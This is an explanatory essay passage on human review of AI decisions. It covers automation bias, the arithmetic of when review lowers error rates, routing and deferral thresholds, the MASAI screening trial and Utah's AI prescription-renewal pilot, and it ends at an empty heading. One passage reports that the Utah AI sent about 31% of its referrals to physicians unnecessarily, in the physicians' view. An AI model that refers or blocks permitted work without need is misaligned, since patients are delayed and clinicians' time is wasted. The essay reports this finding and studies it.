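In the skipped version of the insurer's queue, each of the three adjusters has about 86 seconds per claim. If a careful check takes ten minutes, each adjuster can properly check at most 48 of their 333 daily claims, even if approving the rest takes no time. If they choose those 48 at random and catch 80% of the errors among them, they catch about 12% of the errors in the whole queue.

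In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in the Lancet, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that clinical review often turns into a quick approval, partly because of time pressure. Abulibdeh adds that requiring a human always to be available is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads.

AI can make review take longer. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without AI prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. A hospital that schedules readers on the assumption that AI speeds up reading could leave them too little time for the images with the most prompts.

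Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. Spatola also argues that productivity targets make it reasonable for employees to defer to the AI, because checking takes time that the employer measures, while the benefit is often invisible.

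Reviewers may need more time, but more time isn't enough for them to catch every error. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far more than the insurer's adjusters, and wrong recommendations still lowered the physicians' scores.

### A case the machine has already framed

By the time a case reaches an approval step, the AI system may have selected the evidence, summarised it and proposed an answer. If it overlooked a test result on page 40 of a claimant's medical record, the result will be missing from the summary too. An adjuster who checks only whether the proposed refusal of the claim follows from the summary will find that it does and miss the error.

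A machine can also influence which of several reasonable approaches a person takes. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For four analysis choices and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. On the four choices, the specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

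Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible, but a reviewer's written reasons may not be evidence that they thought independently.

Explanations meant to help reviewers catch a machine's errors can also make a bad answer more convincing. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals submitted to a global health competition. Some evaluators worked alone, some had recommendations from GPT-4, and some had recommendations with written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, those with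 AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. Evaluators who saw written reasons agreed even more often, but their decisions were no better than those made with recommendations alone.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft, reports this effect for subjective criteria, on which evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. Evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds were also more likely to overrule it. Closer checking may have led them to disagree, or they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

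In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that in a newer version of the study, written reasons led evaluators to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. In the 2025 paper, people who saw explanations did better than people without AI, but in the newer version only recommendations without explanations led to an improvement. The panel's verdict is also only a substitute for data on how the proposals turned out.

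Other experiments also provide little evidence that explanations help people catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement apparently came from accepting good advice more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI but did not substantially change accuracy.

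### What it costs to disagree

Agreeing with a machine is usually less work than overruling it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can follow the tool and order a biopsy that the patient probably doesn't need. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and accept the risk of liability if the tool is right.

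Selective feedback can make the penalties even more one-sided. If a loan officer overrules the AI's refusal and the borrower defaults, the bank can trace the bad loan to the officer. If the officer wrongly accepts a refusal, nobody finds out. An officer who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to accept refusals even when the evidence favours the applicant.

Pay can discourage people from looking for problems. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They could ask why an AI system considered one applicant riskier than another. The answer might have revealed that race or gender played a part, but many chose not to ask, especially when their bonus depended on repayment.

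### When review lowers the error rate

Even reviewers who are free to disagree will sometimes turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate, and h the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers spoil. After review, the remaining errors are the ones that reviewers missed and the ones they introduced:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

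Review therefore lowers the error rate only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × h

Suppose an insurer's AI gets 2% of claims wrong. Reviewers correct half of those errors, but they also change 1% of the AI's correct outputs to wrong ones. Among 10,000 claims, the AI makes 200 errors and reviewers correct 100 of them. They also introduce 98 errors among the 9,800 claims the AI got right, so the total falls from 200 errors to 198. At ten minutes a claim, the insurer pays for nearly 1,700 hours of review.

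The insurer wouldn't see this in its override rate. It would see 198 changed decisions and could take them as proof that its adjusters were paying attention, although 98 of the changes were mistakes. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is that more than half of the overrides must be right.

A more accurate model makes the condition harder to meet. The table assumes that reviewers catch half of the AI's errors.

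| AI's error rate | Share of correct outputs that reviewers can spoil before review raises the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

If the error rate of the insurer's model falls from 2% to 0.5%, but its adjusters still catch 50% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, the error rate after review is about 1.2%, more than twice the model's rate alone. Sending adjusters only the claims on which the model is often wrong would make it much easier for review to reduce errors.

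The condition counts all errors equally, though some may do more harm than others. If each error that reviewers catch would have done ten times as much harm as each one they introduce, the benefit side of the inequality is ten times larger. A hospital might sensibly accept several unnecessary follow-up scans for each extra cancer found, even though this increases its total number of errors.

The mammography results from Dratsch and colleagues show how the two sides can compare. The simulated AI was right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%). Applying the readers' accuracy figures to those 40 cases gives the following result.

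| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Only the most experienced group in the table did better than if they had accepted every suggestion, and only by one percentage point. They caught nearly half the errors but lost almost all of the benefit by changing correct suggestions, so a catch rate alone can't establish that review is worthwhile. Because readers were choosing categories on BI-RADS, a scale for grading mammograms, some of the answers they changed from right to wrong may have been only slightly off.

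### Why people with AI often do worse than AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

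Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in an approval step.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same set of experiments, in which the AI had the same accuracy.

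| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's error rate was 27% on both the hotel reviews and the bird images. With people involved, errors on the hotel reviews rose to 31%, so people must have changed at least 4 correct answers to wrong ones per 100 reviews. Errors on the bird images fell to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, or at least 63% of them.

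The condition describes what happened in these tasks but doesn't explain why people's catch rates differed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

Their explanation also reconciles apparently contradictory results. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts the missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' study with a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. AI can improve an average radiologist's overall results while making particular cancers easier to miss. A hospital that compares its staff with and without AI may see a real improvement without discovering that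 the AI would have done better alone.

In the 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty physicians worked through written cases for an hour, using either conventional resources alone or a language model as well. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model evidently failed to use much of what it could have given them, though a language model's answers also depend on how people question it.

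*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) treats results like these as a reason to reconsider what doctors add, but notes that the tests cover only part of medical practice and that many participants had never used advanced generative AI before. Most of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis were equally artificial, and their results varied widely. Together, these findings are enough to expect evidence from a company that claims its approval step reduces errors, but they don't justify removing people from every decision.

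Until outcomes arrive, a company may not know whether its model or its staff are more accurate. It helps to re-review random cases and plant known errors for reviewers to catch, but the company also has to check whether staff were right when they overrode the model.

### Who takes the blame

An approval step that catches few errors can still shift blame to the reviewer for the errors it misses. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem legitimate.

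The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon argues that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who must find errors in systems they can't inspect while caring for patients. Abulibdeh argues that the organisations that design and deploy AI should bear more of the liability.

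The argument matters for error rates as well as fairness. If a hospital can blame a missed cancer on the radiologist who signed the report, it has less reason to pay for a better model or more reading time. The people who could fix the workflow then lose little by leaving it as it is. Disputes over denials at the US insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth also concern whether a doctor's involvement amounted to a real decision.

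The BMJ and Lancet articles present arguments about responsibility but don't measure how often courts or employers blame reviewers. The concern about blame is still plausible wherever a company records the reviewer's name but not the time, evidence and authority the reviewer had.

### Reasons to keep a reviewer anyway

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that human review has purposes other than lowering the average error rate. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover a treatment may reasonably want a named person to answer for the decision, even if a model would make slightly fewer mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. In those cases, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and on average people do better with AI.

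But a signature provides little accountability if the person who signed can't explain the decision. An adjuster who has 86 seconds to review a claim can say only that the model recommended refusing it. More time might not be enough, because the specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment often defended their choices with the agent's arguments. An adjuster can answer for a refusal only after examining the evidence for it.

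People also need a way to contest a decision. A claimant may have sent a letter that never reached the insurer, or missed an appointment for a reason the form had no field for. A person can listen to this and reopen the case. This is a good reason to make appeals accessible, which doesn't require someone to approve every claim beforehand. An insurer could move some of the time its adjusters spend on routine approvals to appeals, but it would still need another safeguard for patients who never appeal.

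Finally, people can deal with cases unlike anything in the model's training data. If a hospital starts using a treatment that didn't exist when the insurer built its model, an adjuster can read the trial results or call a specialist. Such cases are rare, so they barely affect the average error rate, even though the model may handle them far worse than the rest. An adjuster can help only if someone recognises the case is unusual, and the heart-sound trial suggests people often fail to notice when an AI system has stopped being reliable. If unfamiliar claims arrive in the same queue as hundreds of routine ones, with equally confident recommendations, the adjuster will probably approve them too.

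## Choosing which cases a person sees and when review can shrink

The insurer can help adjusters spot unusual claims by sending them fewer routine ones, but it needs a way to tell the two kinds apart. *Routing* is the rule for which cases go to a person and which the AI system settles alone.

To route a claim, an insurer usually takes the model's decision and score and converts the score into the probability that the decision is wrong. It then sends the claim to a person if the expected cost of having them check it is lower than the expected cost of letting the decision stand.

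### A threshold from expected costs

Let p be the probability that the AI's decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision takes effect, and k the cost of a review. As before, c is the reviewers' catch rate and h is the share of correct outputs they spoil.

expected cost without review = p × L

expected cost with review = k + p × (1 − c) × L + (1 − p) × h × L

Review is the cheaper option when:

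p > (k + h × L) / ((c + h) × L)

If reviewers never spoil a correct decision, the threshold is simply k / (c × L).

Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and a wrong decision costs $500. Adjusters catch 80% of wrong decisions but change 1% of correct decisions to wrong ones. Review then saves money when the probability that a decision is wrong exceeds 15 / 405, or about 3.7%.

| Chance that the AI is wrong | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review | Route |
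|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | $15.95 | AI alone |
| 3% | $15.00 | $17.85 | AI alone |
| 5% | $25.00 | $19.75 | Adjuster |
| 20% | $100.00 | $34.00 | Adjuster |

The threshold depends heavily on the loss from a mistake, which can differ between wrong payments and wrong refusals. Suppose a wrong payment costs $500 but a wrong refusal does $5,000 of harm because a patient goes without treatment. The threshold for proposed refusals then falls to about 0.4%. A model that gets 2% of claims wrong will rarely be that reliable on a refusal, so the insurer should have adjusters check nearly all proposed refusals, as it did in the designed version of the queue.

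The result also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If it counts only its own, a wrong refusal that the patient never appeals counts as a saving, and the formula gives no reason to review any refusals. The calculation can protect patients only if the insurer or its regulator puts a value on the harm to them.

A threshold can also send adjusters more claims than they have time to read. The insurer should then rank claims by the average loss a review would prevent, p × c × L. A claim with a 5% chance of error and $10,000 at stake (an expected saving of $400) should come before one with a 20% chance of error and $500 at stake ($80), even though the model is more confident about the first.

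Machines were allowed to decline uncertain cases long before today's AI products. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the best rule for this to work by Chow. In practice, the hard part is estimating p. The probabilities have to be calibrated, and concept drift can make them wrong without changing any scores.

A threshold that suits one kind of work may also be wrong for another. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, measured the share of output a person must still inspect. It set the confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, as a company might set a threshold during a pilot and then apply it to new work. One model scored 92.7% across all the workflows but only 31.9% on reconciliation, which involved checking whether a statement balanced and, if not, by how much it was off. An insurer that sets one threshold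 for both dental and cancer claims could make the same mistake.

### Learning to defer

The calculation above uses the same catch rate for every claim, though adjusters are better at some claims than others. Suppose the insurer has measured the accuracy of its model and of adjusters working alone on two types of claim:

| Type of claim | AI alone | Adjuster alone |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental treatments | 75% | 65% |
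| Hospitals that send handwritten notes | 90% | 98% |

A rule based on the model's confidence would send adjusters the claims for experimental treatments first, because the model is least confident about those. If the adjuster's decision replaces the model's, accuracy on those claims falls by ten percentage points. Adjusters would help more on claims with handwritten notes, where the model is more confident but less accurate than they are.

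*Learning to defer* means training a model to make this choice. Each training case needs the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. If the system keeps a case, the training procedure charges it for any mistake by the AI. If it passes the case on, the procedure charges it for any mistake by the person, plus the cost of the person's time. Over many cases, the system learns which features of a claim predict that a person will do better. It should defer when:

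(chance that the person is right − chance that the AI is right) × L > k

For the handwritten notes, the left side is 0.08 × $500 = $40, well above the $10 cost of a review. For the experimental treatments, it is negative, so a review would make matters worse even if it were free. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that combining people and AI tends to help when people outperform the AI. The insurer could still send experimental treatments to a specialist, whose accuracy may differ considerably from an ordinary adjuster's.

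Learning to defer is difficult when feedback is slow. If outcomes take a year to arrive, the training data describe last year's adjusters and perhaps last year's model. An adjuster's answer is also useful only if the adjuster gave it before seeing the AI's.

Once running, the system collects new human answers mostly on the kinds of claim it already defers. If adjusters get much better at experimental treatments, the system has no way to detect this. The insurer therefore needs to give adjusters some randomly chosen claims of every kind to decide without seeing the AI's answer.

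### Errors the model is sure of

A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A well-made forged invoice may look more regular than a genuine one, so the model gives it a high score and the insurer pays it without an adjuster seeing it. Sending only low-confidence claims to adjusters can't catch such errors, even if the insurer counts more claims as doubtful.

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, found many high-confidence errors when they tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes, no, or that the data were missing or medically ambiguous, and it gave its confidence as a percentage.

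The systems' error rates ranged from 24% to 34% across all answers, and from 16% to 26% in the half of answers each system was most confident about. Stated confidence was therefore informative, but far from enough to identify safe cases.

Some systems' confidence scores were almost useless for choosing which cases to send to a person, because a threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score. The Gemini models output 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values.

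Suppose the insurer's model settles 900 of 1,000 daily claims alone and sends the other 100 to adjusters. If 1% of the 900 are wrong, the model wrongly settles nine claims a day. If a new kind of forgery raises the rate to 3%, it wrongly settles 27. The adjusters' queue and override rate look the same as before because none of the new errors reach them.

Random re-review therefore has to include the 900 claims that the model settles alone. Checking a few extra claims near the threshold would miss the forged invoices, because their scores are far from it. The insurer can calculate the sample size as it did for its earlier random checks, using only the automatic claims.

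### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Two AI systems can be equally accurate and still need very different amounts of review, if one system's confidence follows its errors more closely. To compare systems, Chatrath and colleagues calculated the accuracy of the AI and its reviewers together:

overall accuracy = share settled by AI × AI's accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy on those cases

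They set a target of 76%. For each system, they used 375 cases to find the confidence threshold that met the target with the least review, adding a safety margin of five percentage points. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reached 76%.

Without review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. For a hospital with 1,000 audits a month, that is 392 reviews with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5.

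The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4's about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. As a result, about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 settled alone in the final test were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

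No person reviewed any of these cases, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 would still qualify if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 if they were right at least 67.7% of the time. Real reviewers might be right less often than assumed, since routing gives them the harder cases and they may defer to the AI's answer.

The assumption that reviewers are 90% accurate also limits what the study can show about stricter targets. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. This was almost inevitable, because the safety margin raises the working target to 90%, the same as the reviewers' assumed accuracy.

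Better confidence scores don't always reduce the amount of review needed to meet a particular target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate (66.4%), and Qwen's confidence scores better predicted its errors. But people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases to meet the target, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Many of Qwen's answers shared the same confidence values, so the nearest threshold that met the target sent far more cases to people than necessary. With that review, Qwen's overall accuracy was 87.4%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

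GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least review, at 10.9%, and scored 76.2% in the final test. But the lower end of its confidence range was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. A company that looked only at the score would have cut review because of a result that could easily be due to luck.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides much stronger evidence about routing, because researchers compared two workflows in real use and waited for the outcomes. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could decide which mammograms need two readers.

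The trial's final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and they later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

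The trial reduced human review from two readers to one for many women. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial didn't test leaving the reading to AI alone.

Lund University reports in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that, in its trial, screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, about 88% of the women in the AI group must have had only one.

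These two results were available early but couldn't show how many cancers the new workflow missed. To measure that, the researchers had to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. All participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, more than four and a half years after the trial began.

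| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the AI group's higher sensitivity didn't come from recalling more healthy women. The totals also include any cancers that radiologists missed because the AI hadn't marked them. Taib and colleagues' experiment showed that such misses can happen, but in MASAI they evidently didn't outweigh the benefits of the new workflow.

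MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new workflow is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers chose a margin of 20%, so they needed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.20 times the standard rate. The measured ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI-supported workflow passed because the interval's upper limit was below 1.20.

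It passed only narrowly, and passing doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. The confidence interval includes 1, the value for no difference. For every 100,000 women screened, the data are consistent with anything from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more. The university's headline about fewer missed cancers is true of the women in the trial, but chance could easily explain a difference of 82 against 93.

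Non-inferiority does not mean that the two workflows are equally safe. A health service that considers 18% more interval cancers unacceptable would need a larger trial with a narrower margin. For a service short of radiologists, the same result may be enough, because the most likely outcome is a small improvement with much less reading.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is firmer (p = 0.031), although this was a secondary outcome. Based on the published percentages, screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. So without AI, most of the extra cancers wouldn't have been found during the follow-up period. Some might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could be harder, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish between them.

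The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. A hospital that used the risk scores to save reading time but didn't show radiologists the marks would be using a workflow that MASAI didn't test.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a larger reduction in review with an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews prescriptions. The state plans to move in stages from having physicians check every decision to having them check a sample. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

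Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The AI system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It either refers the case to a physician or recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start new treatments, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

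The signed agreement limits the first stage to 250 patients in total, but according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The agreement covers about 190 drugs in at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals per class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. Reviewing 250 patients in total would mean an average of about 28 patients per class and fewer than two per drug. Some patients renew several prescriptions, which raises these averages, but physicians might still not see a renewal of some of the rarer drugs before the first stage ends.

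The pilot went live around the start of 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe results from the first five months, which the state published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI recommended it.

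The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69% of these referrals and considered the other 31% too cautious. So out of every 100 requests, about six or seven were renewals that the first physician wasn't ready to approve, and about nine were unnecessary referrals.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The 97% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss a problem it never asked about.

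The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the state's medical licensing board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the state had removed one drug from the list. Three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

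In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It warned that without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

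State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that physicians were still approving every renewal in advance and promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase. That is stricter than requiring only 250 patients, but the review plan in the agreement sets no minimum agreement rate or maximum error rate for moving to the next phase.

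The board's argument is weaker against the first phase than against the later ones. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal, so each patient gets at least some clinical judgement, although the physician doesn't meet the patient. In the second, a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a physician finds a mistake. In the third, most renewals will get no physician review unless the AI flags them or the patient or a pharmacist asks for one.

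Fierce Healthcare reported seven months into the partnership that the pilot was still in its first phase. By then, the state had formed a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The agreement ends in late October 2026, 12 months after signing, unless the state grants the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months.

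### What a run without errors can show

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system with rare errors will often get through 250 cases without one. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

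(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors | Serious errors in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (average patients per drug class in Utah's first phase) | about 11% | about 11,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

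The table shows the upper limits on the error rate after a clean record, and the real rate may be far lower. After 250 clean cases, Utah could rule out a serious error rate of one in 50 renewals, but not one in 100. One serious error among the 250 would raise the upper limit to about 1.9%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only half, finding none in 250 cases is consistent with an error rate of about 2.4%. The cases also need to resemble future ones, but the first patients to try an AI renewal service may be younger or healthier than those who come later. Several renewals for the same patient also don't count as independent cases.

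Changes to the system weaken the evidence further. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could respond to the AI's overly cautious referrals by tuning it to approve more renewals. Those extra approvals would come from cases the AI had previously sent to a physician, so the earlier clean record would provide little evidence about them. The company also hopes to add new medicines. In commentary quoted by TechTarget, Stanford's Michelle Mello warns that vendors may make significant changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny it first received.

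Even a perfect record in the first two phases wouldn't rule out harms that take time to appear. A patient's kidney function might slowly decline while they renew a blood pressure medicine every 90 days, and each renewal could look reasonable to a physician who sees only the AI's questions and the patient's answers. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of Mello's commentary, points out that doctors often use an expiring prescription to get patients to come in, and may find other health problems during the visit. If the visit never happens, the people reviewing the renewal won't see the problems it would have uncovered.

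Reviewing more cases can lower the upper limit on visible errors, but it can't reveal these delayed harms. To find them, the state would need to follow patients for months after their renewals and compare their hospital admissions, test results and missed check-ups with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. The MASAI researchers made such a comparison by assigning women at random and waiting two years. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of, but the company may never hear about a patient who ends up in hospital six months later.

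Review can also shrink faster for some drugs than for others. Utah's list includes vitamin D, blood thinners and a medicine for irregular heart rhythm. A wrong renewal of a blood thinner can do far more harm than one of vitamin D, so it justifies review at a much lower chance of error. The state could let the AI renew vitamin D without advance approval after a few hundred error-free cases, while physicians keep approving every blood thinner renewal in advance until thousands of cases and some long-term outcomes are available. If a random check then found a serious error, or Doctronic changed the model, physicians could go back to approving renewals of the affected drugs in advance.

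## Designing the reviewer's task

Once the insurer decides that an adjuster should review a refusal, it has to design the review. The screen could start with the model's recommendation, the medical record, or an empty box for the adjuster's own decision. The adjuster might have one minute or fifteen, and might be able to pay the claim or only send it back. If the insurer gets these choices wrong, it won't learn that from outcomes for months.

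### What the reviewer sees first

The most common layout shows the reviewer the AI's output first. For example, an insurance adjuster sees the model's proposed refusal of a claim and approves or changes it. This is quick because the adjuster starts from a draft, but experiments on automation bias show that a draft can easily influence the person checking it.

In another layout, the adjuster reads the file and records a provisional decision before the software shows the model's answer. The adjuster can then change the decision. The insurer pays for a full reading of every case, but it learns how often the model's answer led adjusters to correct a wrong decision and how often it led them to abandon a correct one.

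In the remaining layout, the adjuster decides the claim without help, and the AI then checks the finished work and interrupts only if it finds a problem. If the AI misses an error, the result is usually no worse than it would have been without AI, unless adjusters become careless because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs meant to make people think before they accept AI advice, such as asking for their own decision first. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses a design by asking reviewers what they like may choose a less effective one.

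The order made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues in which 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with conventional resources. Deciding first could still have a benefit that these averages don't show, because it should help mainly when the AI is wrong, and in this trial the AI was usually right.

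Having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer works only if they take that first decision seriously. An insurance adjuster in a hurry could enter "refuse" for every claim and wait for the model's answer. The insurer can check for this by measuring how long adjusters spend before their first decision and how often they reverse it.

### Guardrailed AMIE: the AI drafts and a physician approves

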